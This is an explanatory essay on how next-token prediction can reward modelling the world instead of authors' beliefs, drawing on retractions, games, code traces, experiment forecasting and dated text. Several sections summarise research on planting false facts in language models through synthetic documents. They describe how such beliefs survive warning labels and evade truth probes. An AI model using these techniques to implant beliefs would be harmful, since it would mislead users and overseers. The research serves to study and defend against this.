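A court's findings about a fraud are a formal correction. Most errors are corrected less formally, if at all. Someone objects on a forum, a newspaper prints an erratum, a fact-checker looks into a rumor, or a journal retracts a paper. People also report outcomes, such as who won an election whose result a columnist had predicted. Whether and how people correct a claim depends partly on whether it is wrong, so this text can reward a model for representing the facts even when the claim's author is sincerely mistaken.

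Corrections, rebuttals and settled disputes can make next-token prediction reward modeling the world in two ways. Within a document, a model that has learned that a claim is wrong can predict the objection to it. Across documents, a model that has learned how a dispute ended can better predict what people write about it afterwards.

### Foreseeing an objection

On a hypothetical forum about history, half of the dates posted are wrong. The first reply objects to 40 percent of the wrong dates and 10 percent of the right ones. A predictor that can't distinguish wrong dates from right ones assigns a 25 percent chance of an objection to each date, and its average loss in predicting objections is 0.81 bits. Information about the correct dates reduces this only slightly, to 0.72 bits.

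Predicting what an objection says saves more bits than predicting that one will come. Suppose someone writes that the Eiffel Tower opened in 1899, and the reply begins "No, it opened in". If a predictor would otherwise consider 32 years equally likely, knowing that the answer is 1889 saves 5 bits. Objections follow 40 percent of the wrong dates, so if they always give the right year, the average saving is 2 bits per wrong date, or 1 bit per post. That is about eleven times the saving from predicting that an objection will come. Errata and fact-checks work similarly, because they usually quote the false claim and then give the facts.

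An objection is weak evidence that a claim is wrong, because people also object to true claims. If 90 percent of the forum's dates were right, 69 percent of the objections would be to right dates. On some subjects, the truth may even attract more objections than the error. A doctor who posts that cracking your knuckles is harmless might draw more objections than someone who posts that it causes arthritis. Predicting those replies requires a model of what the forum's readers believe.

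### A disputed superconductor

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, normally only when it is very cold. In 2023 the journal *Nature* retracted a paper that had reported one working at close to room temperature. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (Thelwall, 2026) quotes the notice, which states that the retracted paper misdescribed where the materials came from, what the researchers measured and how they processed the data.

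In a hypothetical case, another lab announces such a material, and half of all such announcements turn out to be true. The table uses invented document counts to show how much knowing whether this announcement is true would reduce a predictor's loss.

| Stage | Documents | How they depend on the truth | Saving per document (bits) | Total saving (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 300 news stories | They all repeat the claim, true or not | 0 | 0 |
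| Replication | 5 reports from other labs | 80 percent report success if the claim is true, 10 percent if it is false | 0.40 | 2 |
| After the dispute | 100 reviews, textbooks and articles | 95 percent give the correct outcome | 0.71 | 71 |

The total of 73 bits exceeds the one-bit limit for a yes/no fact because a language model usually predicts each document without seeing the others. A model that hasn't learned the outcome therefore incurs extra loss on every document that depends on it. The model also has to keep predicting the original claim in the 300 early stories, so it has to distinguish text written before the dispute ended from text written afterward.

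A model could get nearly all of this saving by learning what physicists ended up saying about the material. So for any one dispute, the second route rewards learning the fact only if the dispute ends with the right answer.

A model that has never read how a dispute ended would predict the text better if it could judge from the announcement whether the claim was likely to hold up, for example by noticing that the resistance measurements look wrong. The training text contains a great many settled disputes, and the model could use this skill on all of them.

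### How often journals retract papers

Corrections are much rarer than errors. In *The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries*, Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) counted about 31,000 retracted works among more than 107 million published from 1992 to 2021, or roughly 3 in 10,000. *Prevalence and Trends in Global Retractions Explored Through a Topic Lens* (2025) cites earlier estimates of 2 to 8 in 10,000. The rate has doubled about every 5.6 years and reached 12 in 10,000 for papers published in 2021. The Scientist's *Rising Retraction Rates a Symptom of a Strained System* reports almost 8,000 retractions in the health and life sciences in 2023.

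If journals retract 0.12 percent of papers, perfectly predicting which ones would reduce a model's loss on whether a paper is retracted by only 0.013 bits per paper. It could reduce the loss on the wording of retraction notices by more, but there are few notices.

Retraction is also an imperfect sign that a claim is false. A paper with invented data can reach a true conclusion by luck, and journals probably never retract most papers that are honestly mistaken. Venturini and colleagues found that papers from China and India have about 4.5 times the global retraction rate, while those from the United States have about a fifth of the global rate. Rates also vary widely between publishers. These differences may partly reflect how much bad research there is and partly how hard people look for it. Either way, a model could predict many retractions from a paper's country and publisher without assessing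 whether its claims are true.

Half of all retractions in the last decade came more than about two years after publication, and researchers go on citing retracted papers afterward. Those citations add to the text that supports the retracted claims. Rebuttals can add to such text too, since an article debunking the ten-percent myth has to state the myth. A model trained on the article learns to predict both the myth and its denial.

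### What models know about retracted papers

Thelwall gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers and asked whether journals had retracted them. The papers were among the retracted ones that had received the most attention online, and journals had retracted them all at least nine months before the models' training data ended. GPT OSS 120B recognized 18 percent of the retractions, Gemma 3 27B 16 percent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 percent.

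The correct answers weren't lucky guesses, because the models wrongly called other papers retracted only about 0.1 percent of the time, and all three recognized the same 14 retractions, where independent guessing would have produced an overlap of about 0.5. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. Gemma attributed the superconductor retraction to fabricated data and results that others couldn't reproduce, which aren't the reasons given in the notice.

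When the models answered that a journal hadn't retracted a paper, they often cited the lack of any sign of a retraction in the abstract. An abstract written before the retraction wouldn't mention it, and "no" is a good default because journals retract so few papers. But three papers in the comparison set turned out to have "RETRACTED:" in their titles, and when given the full text, the models got eight of nine answers about them right.

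Thelwall's test doesn't measure whether the models treat the papers' claims as true. A model could have learned that a material doesn't superconduct without connecting that fact to a particular abstract. The models had also been post-trained and couldn't search the web.

### Training on text that labels a claim false

Models fine-tuned on false stories often assert them as true even when the training documents carry prominent warnings that the stories are false, an effect known as negation neglect. A retraction notice published elsewhere should be easier to miss than a warning inside the document.

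In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on documents containing false stories. One set of about 10,000 documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 meters at the 2024 Olympics. Each document began and ended with a warning that none of it had happened. After training, the model identified the story as fictional in only 22 percent of its answers, the same as after training on the documents without warnings. Across four sets of false stories, the rate was between 0 and 22 percent with warnings and between 1 and 30 percent without them.

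The model could store the stories as fiction. Penman trained a separate module to alter the updates to the model's parameters during fine-tuning. With this module and no warnings in the documents, the model identified the stories as fictional in 76 to 94 percent of its answers.

The loss is a plausible explanation. Most of the tokens in these documents tell the story, and the model has to predict them regardless of the warning. Learning that Sheeran won would lower the loss on these documents about as much as learning that there are false stories in which he won, and almost nothing else in the fine-tuning text covers that race. An ordinary corpus, by contrast, contains many accurate reports of the race, and a model that expected Sheeran's name in them would have a high loss on those reports. So these experiments largely remove the second route, in which other documents reward learning the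 facts.

Something similar can happen outside the laboratory when nobody else has written about a claim. In early 2024, Swedish researchers posted two blog posts and two research reports about bixonimania, a disease they had invented. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name translates as "lying loser". Several chatbots described the disease as real anyway. Futurism reports that ChatGPT said it was probably made up, then changed its answer a few days later. Some of these chatbots search the web, so they may have found the reports online rather than in their training data.

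Labels seem to work much better when the model has to predict the correction itself. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four post-trained models on 1,611 false claims, each followed by a correction based on a fact-checker's work. These made up 5 percent of the training data, and the rest was accurate questions and answers. The models' average rate of rejecting new false claims rose from 45.8 to 76.0 percent. Models trained only on health claims also rejected 62 percent of false political claims and 69 percent of false scientific ones.

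In this setup, as on the history forum, knowing that a claim is false directly helps a model predict the next words. But every claim in the training pairs was false, so a model could also have lowered its loss by learning to reject claims in general. Raza and colleagues leave the risk of rejecting too many claims to future work.

### False facts that clash with everything else

If other documents push a model towards the facts, a false claim should be harder to teach it the more the claim conflicts with what the model has already learned. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested 24 false claims on Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, in *Believe It or Not*. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles and textbook passages, and fine-tuned the model on these plus an equal number of ordinary web pages.

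The planted facts ranged from plausible recent events, such as a golfer turning down a rival league, to "egregious" claims, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers measured how deeply the model believed a planted fact by testing whether it used the fact in related tasks, defended it when challenged and represented it like a real fact.

Most of the plausible facts passed the tests. A model that had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F used that temperature when asked to write recipes or code for an oven. Telling models that someone had just trained them on something false, and that they should reason from first principles, made little difference. Four rounds of argument with another model also made little difference. In a separate test on a reasoning model, thinking for longer didn't help either.

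The egregiously false facts were less robust. The model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The probability the original model assigned to a false answer was a fairly good predictor of how well planting would work, with an R² of about 0.6 on most tests.

Truth probes gave similar results. Ordinary probes usually classified the planted facts as true and the real facts they had replaced as false, except when the planted facts were among the most egregious. The researchers then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller model and trained probes specifically to tell them apart. These probes caught most of the falsehoods but missed all of those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

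Models learned the false claims about earlier events even though some of the original training text contradicted them. A few conflicting documents therefore don't seem to do much to stop a model from learning a false claim. A vast amount of text about orbits, tides and falling objects supports the law of gravity, which may be why a false version of it is harder to sustain. The categories also differ in other ways, so this evidence for the second route is only suggestive.

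Planting a false belief also took a lot of text, usually 2,000 to 10,000 documents (1 to 5 million tokens), and more for egregious ones. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), researchers trained a model to accept whatever facts its prompt listed, using only 200 to 500 documents per fact. Those beliefs were easier to dislodge in arguments than beliefs instilled by 10,000 documents about a single fact.

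Slocum and colleagues also began each document with a warning that it was synthetic text meant to make a model believe something false. One version listed exactly which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief in the egregious facts but had little or no effect on belief in the others, although the models readily recognized the documents as untrustworthy when asked. Replacing credible people and institutions in the documents with unknown ones made no difference, which fits poorly with the idea that models learn more from reliable sources.

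One kind of warning did keep the model from believing the false claims. The researchers trained it on conversations whose instructions called the claims false and told the model to pretend they were true. The instruction to pretend may have given the model another way to account for the false statements.

### Learning the truth after the error

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used a real rumor about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Facebook posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit on purpose.

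The researchers trained a Qwen3.5 model on the false posts, on corrected versions or on unrelated text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. The model claimed in 15 of 36 answers that there had been arson arrests after training on the false posts, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected versions and 1 of 36 after the unrelated text. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while the other 8 made the claim without it. None of the training sets paired a false post with its correction, as a fact-check would.

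In another experiment, they trained models first on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin" and then on the true versions. The models then preferred the right capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But they failed at a game in which a fixed rule used their answers to yes/no questions to pick the capital from eight cities. These models got 10.8 percent right, where chance is 12.5 percent, while models that had never seen the false statements got 88.4 percent.

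When the false statements appeared alongside the true ones from the start, the corrected models got 82.7 percent right in the game. This setup is closer to ordinary training, where errors and their corrections are usually mixed together.

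## Tables, logs, measurements and program outputs

Some text, such as the temperatures an automatic weather station logs every ten minutes, has no author whose beliefs a model could learn instead of the facts. To predict the next reading, a model has to represent something about the air outside, even if only that its temperature seldom changes much in ten minutes.

Server logs and program outputs are similar. People have more influence over game records and experimental results, since they choose the moves and write up the experiments, but the rules of the game and the outcome of the experiment limit what they can honestly write. Market prices depend on beliefs, but on those of thousands of traders rather than one writer. They are also hard to predict, because traders who foresee a rise buy until the price has risen.

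### Text that is harder to predict than to write

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it. For example, if each row of a list gives the product of two primes followed by the primes themselves, a predictor has to factor the product, while the writer could start with the primes and multiply them. Scientists writing the results section of a paper only had to run the experiment and write down what happened, but a predictor has to foresee it. News stories also report events that perhaps no human could have predicted.

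Yudkowsky extends the argument to human mistakes. He argues that predicting which error a particular person will make takes detailed knowledge of that person, even though making the error takes no skill. He also cites a remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that learning to predict text means learning to predict the causal processes of which the text is a shadow.

Suppose that each row in the list of primes contains two different three-digit primes, the smaller one first, and their product, such as 101, 103 and 10,403. There are 143 three-digit primes, which make 10,153 possible pairs. If a program picked the pairs at random, no predictor can have an expected loss below log₂ 10,153, or 13.3 bits, per row. This is true whether the product comes first or last, because the primes and their product determine each other.

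The order does change what the predictor has to compute. Whichever comes first, the primes or the product, accounts for all 13.3 bits. Predicting the product from the primes then takes only multiplication, while predicting the primes from the product takes factoring. The table compares an ideal predictor with one that can multiply and divide but not factor. The second predictor also learns nothing about the smaller prime from the product.

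| Order of the row | Loss of the ideal predictor (bits) | Loss without factoring (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Primes, then product | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| Product, then primes | 13.3 | 20.2 |

The extra 6.9 bits come from guessing the smaller prime. Division then gives the larger one. With 150-digit primes, the gap would be almost 490 bits per row. An ordinary computer could still write such a row in a moment, but no known method could factor the product with the small amount of computation a language model does per token.

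The commenter titotal objected that a model trained on human chess games would focus on the psychology of players such as Magnus Carlsen, and would lose badly to a chess program built to win. Tom Shlomi replied in the same thread that texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it. If the winner appears before the moves in the training text, a good enough predictor could play better than any human when given a heading that lists its own side as the winner. Shlomi expected the limits of training and of the networks, not the loss function, to keep future GPTs from reaching the extreme version of this, which would amount to solving any puzzle whose answer is easy to check.

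### Why a hard task may teach a model little

Paul Christiano replied that he also expected GPTs to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he doubted that the difficulty of the task reveals much about models far from that limit. In his analogy, you play rock paper scissors and see your opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is in some sense harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. A program that wins a third of its games hasn't learned to break the encryption, so we can't judge its abilities by the difficulty of perfect play.

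Jan Kulveit argues that people and models have limited computation, so they have to use it where it reduces their errors most and don't try to predict everything as well as an unlimited mind could. Some people's attempts to predict lottery numbers, for example, don't reveal much about what people can do. Kulveit thinks the simplest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to imitate the process that causes them, while trying to predict their random errors would usually waste computation.

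In the list of primes, the commas and the number of digits are the easiest things to learn. Learning that three-digit primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9 lowers the loss by about 1.3 bits per prime and takes no arithmetic. Multiplication is harder, and factoring is harder still. A model might stop improving at any of these stages, so Yudkowsky's argument shows only that the loss continues to reward better predictions beyond human ability. A second commenter, BabyBeluga, defended the post by saying that this was its whole point and that even skilled engineers had missed it.

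Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, while working out what a person would write, or in the text it predicts that person would write. One could test this by asking a model how a news story will end, then asking it to predict the words of somebody reasoning about the question step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano expected each method to be better in some ways. A model could therefore reach correct conclusions about the world partly through its model of authors, which makes modeling authors harder to separate from modeling the world than it seems from a list of temperatures.

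### Working out the board from a list of moves

Games are a good test of whether models learn the process behind a record, because the rules are known exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board, and each move flips any lines of the opponent's discs that it traps. A game record lists only the squares played, so a reader has to work out all the flips to know who owns each disc.

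Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters, trained only to predict the next move in records of Othello games, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). The games consisted of random legal moves, so no player's beliefs or plans affected them. The model never saw a board or the rules, but *How High Is 0.6?* reports that its predicted move was legal in 99.94 percent of positions.

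Probes can also read the board from the model's activations. When the researchers labeled discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, a linear probe identified the state of a square with 99 percent accuracy. Much of this accuracy could come from remembering who played where, since a classifier that knew this but ignored all flips was right 81 percent of the time. The probe made about 92 percent fewer errors than that classifier. When the researchers labeled discs as black or white instead, a linear probe was right only 74 percent of the time, less often than the classifier.

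Editing the activations gives stronger evidence that the model uses this board. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), when researchers changed a disc on the internal board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. *MetaOthello* (2026) defines a world model as an internal representation from which one can reconstruct the hidden state of the process that generated the data. By that definition, Othello-GPT learned a world model from next-token prediction, though the world it models is only a board game.

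In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained chess models with 86 million parameters on move sequences, then tested them against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. Against models trained on random games with next-token prediction, the opponent drew an illegal move at least 97 percent of the time, even when the models had trained on 10 million games.

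The models did much better against ordinary opponents. One trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 10.7 percent of games against an opponent playing random legal moves, compared with 82.3 percent for one trained on 500,000 high-quality games. None of the 24 models was fully reliable. Human games also make the rules harder to learn, because good players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, and next-token prediction doesn't distinguish moves that are missing because they are bad from those that are missing because they are illegal.

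In most of these chess models, the board representation that a linear probe could decode had no causal role in predicting the next move. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while the best Othello probes used an earlier one, so the chess models may use a board representation that these probes missed. Still, a model can predict a record well without having learned all the rules behind it, and predicting the record's ordinary contents may rarely require the rest.

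### What a program does when it runs

The line "x = foo(y)" sets x to the value the function foo returns, but the surrounding code seldom contains that value. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) argues that next-token prediction on ordinary code therefore gives only a sparse signal about what programs do. Models learn the patterns of the language, but not which values x can take or which branch of the function will run.

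The training signal is much stronger when the text includes the program's output. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) found that suitable networks can learn to track a program's variables through next-token prediction if the program prints the variables' values as it runs. Real code often doesn't show these intermediate steps. When such a program chooses a branch at random or depends on another computer's reply, the predictor has to track several possible states and their probabilities.

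Developers can create the missing text by running programs and recording each step in an execution trace. This produced 1.3 million pairs of programs and traces for CodeAlchemy, with 7.4 billion tokens in 14 programming languages. *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026) describes Code World Model, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on traces of more than 120 million functions. It can reliably predict how Python programs run, line by line. The model learned to do this by predicting text that developers generated for training and that people would rarely publish.

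*Thinking Machines* (2025) argues that ordinary language models rely on statistical patterns in familiar code rather than really simulating programs, so their grasp of a program's state breaks down when the code departs from those patterns. But in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly predicted the final state of a randomly generated 492-line program full of calculations that no programmer would write, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of that claim. This was a single success in a paper with a sceptical title. Gemini had also been through post-training, so the result isn't evidence about text prediction alone.

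### Forecasting the results of experiments

Predicting a results section takes more than applying fixed, fully known rules. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 recent abstracts from the *Journal of Neuroscience* and wrote a second version of each with a substantially different result. They asked 171 neuroscientists to pick the original. Each model's pick was the version with lower perplexity, a measure of surprise computed from the same token probabilities that next-token training improves.

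The 15 models averaged 81.4 percent, compared with 63.4 percent for the neuroscientists. Base models did slightly better than versions trained for conversation. The models did much worse when they were given only the altered passages, so they must have used the background and methods as well as the wording of the results. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

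The models didn't seem to be predicting what a neuroscientist would expect. An item's difficulty for a model correlated at only 0.15 with its difficulty for the experts, but at 0.75 with its difficulty for other models. This is some of the best evidence that next-token prediction can teach a model regularities in the world that experts overlook. But the correct answers were the results scientists had reported, which may differ from what happens in brains.

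Other studies test post-trained models, usually by asking them directly for a forecast. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). These experiments measure what people think, so a good model of beliefs is also a good model of the facts.

Experiments in the natural sciences better distinguish modeling the world from modeling what authors believe. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and human experts on 405 recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether newer models could predict how proposed changes to a machine-learning program would affect its score. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment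 Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) compared forecasts that models made from the published plans of economics studies with results released after the models' training data ended.

| Study | Best or average model result | Human result | Text prediction alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 81.4% correct on average | 63.4% correct | Yes, for the base models |
| Hewitt and colleagues | Correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects | Equal or worse | No |
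| Sehwag and colleagues | 26% correct at best | About 20% correct | No |
| Bansal and colleagues | Right direction for 82% of changes at best | Not tested | No |
| Vivalt | Median error of 0.053 standard deviations | Not tested | No |

The percentages aren't comparable between rows. Luo and colleagues offered two options, so guessing would give 50 percent, while many of Sehwag and colleagues' questions required a number or a written explanation. Vivalt's figure is for GPT-6 Astra on 862 forecasts from 21 papers. Using the average effect in the other papers as the forecast gave a median error of 0.082 standard deviations, so the model's forecasts contained information about the particular studies.

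Bansal and colleagues found that even the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, underestimated the changes. The R² between its predictions and the actual changes was 0.49, and it fell to 0.35 when the model reasoned least before answering. Some of its skill therefore comes from reasoning, which post-training encourages. An earlier paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), tested whether models could predict which of two research ideas would work better. Unmodified models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance, while a version of GPT-4.1 trained on past results and able to search for papers was right 77 percent of the time.

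Forecasters also need to know when to trust their own predictions. In the study by Sehwag and colleagues, experts were right about 5 percent of the time on questions they judged impossible to answer without doing the experiment, and about 80 percent of the time on those they judged most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent regardless of how predictable they rated the questions. Vivalt's newer models did better in economics. Their predicted ranges contained the result about as often as they were meant to, and their errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider.

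### How people shape the data they publish

Beliefs and motives can still affect text that consists of numbers. Suppose that 20 percent of new treatments work, and that every study of them reaches the right conclusion. Researchers publish 80 percent of the studies that find an effect and 20 percent of those that don't. Out of 100 studies, they publish 16 of each kind. An ideal predictor of published papers therefore gives "the treatment worked" a probability of 0.5 and has an average loss of 1 bit. A predictor that used the true rate of 0.2 would average 1.32 bits.

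So training on the published papers rewards a model for learning what researchers choose to publish as well as what works. Registering a study in advance makes an unwelcome result harder to hide. Vivalt suggests that the many randomized trials in the sample may also reduce selective reporting.

People also round and invent numbers. If an observer reads a rain gauge by eye, too many of the readings may end in 0 or 5, and a good predictor will learn this habit as well as the rainfall. When someone makes up a table of results, the numbers depend on what that person thinks real results look like, so predicting them requires a model of the author. Automatic sensors can also record wrong values. A thermometer in direct sun logs a temperature well above that of the air, and the loss rewards predicting the logged temperature.

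### Repetition in machine-made text

Most of a typical log can be predicted without knowing much about the machine that produced it. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, Shin and Kim (2026) measured how much gzip, a program that shortens files by finding repeated strings, could compress various kinds of text. They also trained models with 336 million parameters on each kind and recorded the lowest loss on text held back from training.

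| Text | Compressed size, as a share of the original | Lowest loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Chess moves | 38.6% | 0.84 |
| Source code | 19.9% | 1.86 |
| Table of road accidents | 6.8% | 0.17 |
| System logs | 6.3% | 0.93 |
| Census records | 4.9% | 0.26 |

Gzip contains no information about road accidents, yet it shrank the accident table by more than 93 percent. Shin and Kim also measured 64 collections of text that programs hadn't generated, and none shrank below 9.2 percent of its original size. The models' lowest loss on Korean web text was 4.91 nats per token, far above their loss on any text in the table. These losses are only roughly comparable because tokens cover different amounts of text in each collection and the models were small.

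Once a model has learned the format of the accident table, even perfect knowledge of every accident could lower its loss by at most another 0.17 nats per token. That reduction would come mostly from the few tokens that vary, such as the number of vehicles or the time of the crash. A model may therefore get much less training in how the world works from machine-generated tokens than one would expect from their number.

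Many of these tokens never reach a model because developers usually filter web pages before training. Common rules discard pages with a lot of repeated text or few complete sentences, and a server log would break both rules. Execution traces are an exception because developers add them on purpose.

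## Outdated claims and the date of writing

An automatic weather station records the time of every reading. Most other text has no reliable date, yet its date affects what it claims and whether the claim is true. A reader today might call either of these claims outdated:

- A 1999 newspaper puts the world's population at six billion. This was right at the time, and the world has changed since.
- An 1850 medical manual blames cholera on bad air. This was already wrong, because cholera spread mainly through contaminated water then as it does now. Only doctors' beliefs have changed.

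A model can predict the newspaper's figure if it has a dated model of the world, one that covers how things stood in each year. To predict the manual, it needs a dated model of belief. If it doesn't know when a text was written, it also has to estimate that. Writing y for the year of writing, t for the next token and c for the text so far, an ideal predictor gives

P(t | c) = Σ P(y | c) × P(t | y, c)

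### A president and a disease

Suppose the sentence "President ___ made a speech today" is equally common in American texts in every year from 1990 to 2019, that it always refers to the sitting president, and that new presidents take over on New Year's Day. The missing name is then "Bush" in 11 of the 30 years (counting father and son), "Clinton" in 8, "Obama" in 8 and "Trump" in 3.

In a hypothetical collection of medical texts, half from 1850 and half from 1950, authors complete the sentence "Cholera spreads through" with "air" or "water". Ninety percent of the 1850 authors write "air", compared with 1 percent of the 1950 authors.

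| Predictor | Loss on the president's name (bits) | Loss on "air" or "water" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know the date | 1.88 | 0.99 |
| Knows the date and the facts at that date, and expects authors to be right 99 percent of the time | 0.01 | 3.03 |
| Knows the date and what authors believed at that date | 0 | 0.27 |

Journalists know who the president is, so a model of what was true at the date of writing predicts the name almost perfectly. On the cause of cholera, the same approach does worse than ignoring the date, because it gives "air" a probability of 1 percent in texts where 90 percent of authors write it.

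The fact that cholera spreads through contaminated water would still help to predict other text from the 1850s. During London's 1854 epidemic, the death rate in houses supplied by one water company was more than eight times the rate in houses supplied by another, which drew its water from further up the Thames. A model that had learned how cholera spreads would give those figures a higher probability than most doctors of the time would have. Old medical writing can therefore reward a model for learning both the mistaken theory and the facts that refute it.

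Even a small clue about the date can improve the prediction. If the article about the president mentions an iPhone, it must date from 2007 or later. Assuming such articles are equally common in each year from then on, the average loss on the name falls from 1.88 to 1.33 bits.

### Whether models work out the date

In *A Model of the Language Process*, Duderstadt and Helm (2026) tested a network on the sentence about the president. They took an existing network that fills gaps in text and trained it further on American English from 1990 to 2019, with a token for the year at the start of each document. They hid that token 90 percent of the time, so the network had to predict the year from the words. It picked the exact year 70 percent of the time.

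The network was much worse at using the year to predict the president. It filled the gap with "Obama" whichever year the researchers gave it. They got the right presidents by working backwards. They put each of four names in the gap, measured the probability the network then gave to each year, and used Bayes' rule to calculate a probability for each name, treating the names as equally likely beforehand. An ideal predictor wouldn't need this correction. The network had information about dates that it didn't use when it filled the gap, perhaps because its original training text had no dates.

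van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, looked at next-token predictors. After "In 1960 there", a model should expect "was", and after a year in the future it should expect "will". The year at which present and future forms become more probable than past ones is, in effect, the model's current year. Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by about 10 months on average.

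A model could learn this without any general idea of the present. When the researchers counted which tenses appeared with which years in samples of OLMo 2's training text, the counts implied similar current years. When the prompt specified a different current year, post-trained models gave that year in 94.6 percent of cases when asked what year it was, but shifted their tenses to match in only 1.7 percent. An ideal predictor would use its estimate of the date both to state the year and to choose tenses.

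Researchers have found several kinds of information about time in models' activations:

- In OLMo 2 7B, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction that affects the tense. Replacing its value with the value from another year changes the verb that the model predicts.
- Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, found attention heads that help models recall what was true in a particular year. Disabling them harmed this kind of recall but not recall of facts that don't change.
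- *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that activations linearly encode the order in which a model learned things during training.

The first two involve years that the prompt states, and the third involves the order of training. A model could have all three without being able to date an undated page. Probes can also mislead. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests them on people's birth years and finds that they tend to favor directions that don't steer the model's output as expected. Duderstadt and Helm's network, with 70 percent accuracy, is better evidence that a network can date text from its wording, but it was trained specifically to do this. Next-token prediction rewards dating text only where the date helps to predict the words.

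### Loss on newer text

Models predict text less well the further it postdates their training data. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) credits early work by Lazaridou and colleagues with showing this. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) trained a separate 411-million-parameter model on each year of three collections of web text, the longest covering 2013 to 2025. For each year's text, they compared the loss of the model trained on that year with the losses of the models trained on other years.

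The extra loss grew steadily with the number of years between the training text and the test text. It was also larger when the test text was the newer of the two.

Changes in the facts probably explain only part of this. Documents also became longer over the period, and their mix of topics shifted. In 2017, the organization that collects the pages started covering many more sites. Text that looks AI-generated became much more common after ChatGPT's release.

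The years also refer to when the pages were collected, not when they were written. *TiMoE* (2025), which trains separate networks on different periods, notes that its time slices therefore contain material from various earlier dates. This may help explain the asymmetry, since a 2020 collection can include pages from 2015 but a 2015 collection can't include pages from 2020.

Older knowledge remains useful for prediction even after newer text appears. *TiC-LM* (2025) used 114 successive collections of web pages and found that models that continued training only on new collections got significantly worse at predicting older ones. To stay good at both, they had to keep training on some old text.

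Question-answering tests can miss the effect of time. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on scientific papers from a 26-month period. When the models answered questions written by a language model, their accuracy didn't fall for papers published after the training data ended, but it did fall on fill-in-the-blank questions about the same papers. Filling in a blank is closer to next-token prediction because it requires the paper's own words.

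### Training on dated text

Undated training text from many years describes several people as the governor of Alaska, with little to indicate when each description applied. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained models on text together with its date, which improved recall of facts from the period the text covered.

According to *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), the usefulness of a document's date depends on the order of training. If documents from all years are shuffled together, the model can use the year to predict which of several conflicting claims to expect. The year adds much less when the model trains in chronological order, because neighboring documents mostly agree. A given model's total loss on the whole collection is the same in either order, so two training runs with the same overall objective can reward the use of dates to different degrees.

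The order of the training data also affected how quickly models learned new facts. At 110 million parameters, replacing an old fact took 53 training steps after chronological training and 89 after shuffled training.

### When a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually state a cutoff date for a model's training data, but *Dated Data* (2024) found that a model's information about a given source often reflects a different date. New collections of web pages contain a lot of old material, and developers miss many near-copies of old pages when they remove duplicates.

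In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) used 1,713 questions about news events that nobody could have reliably answered in advance to find the dates at which models' knowledge drops off. The accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B fell sharply in September 2023, although OpenAI gave its cutoff as July 2024. When asked for its cutoff, the model answered September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy dropped in February 2023 and again in December 2024, close to its stated cutoff of January 2025. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the two drops correspond to different stages of training.

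Post-training can also hide a model's knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a version of GPT-4o that denied knowing about any event after its stated cutoff of October 2023, though its actual knowledge may have extended a few months further.

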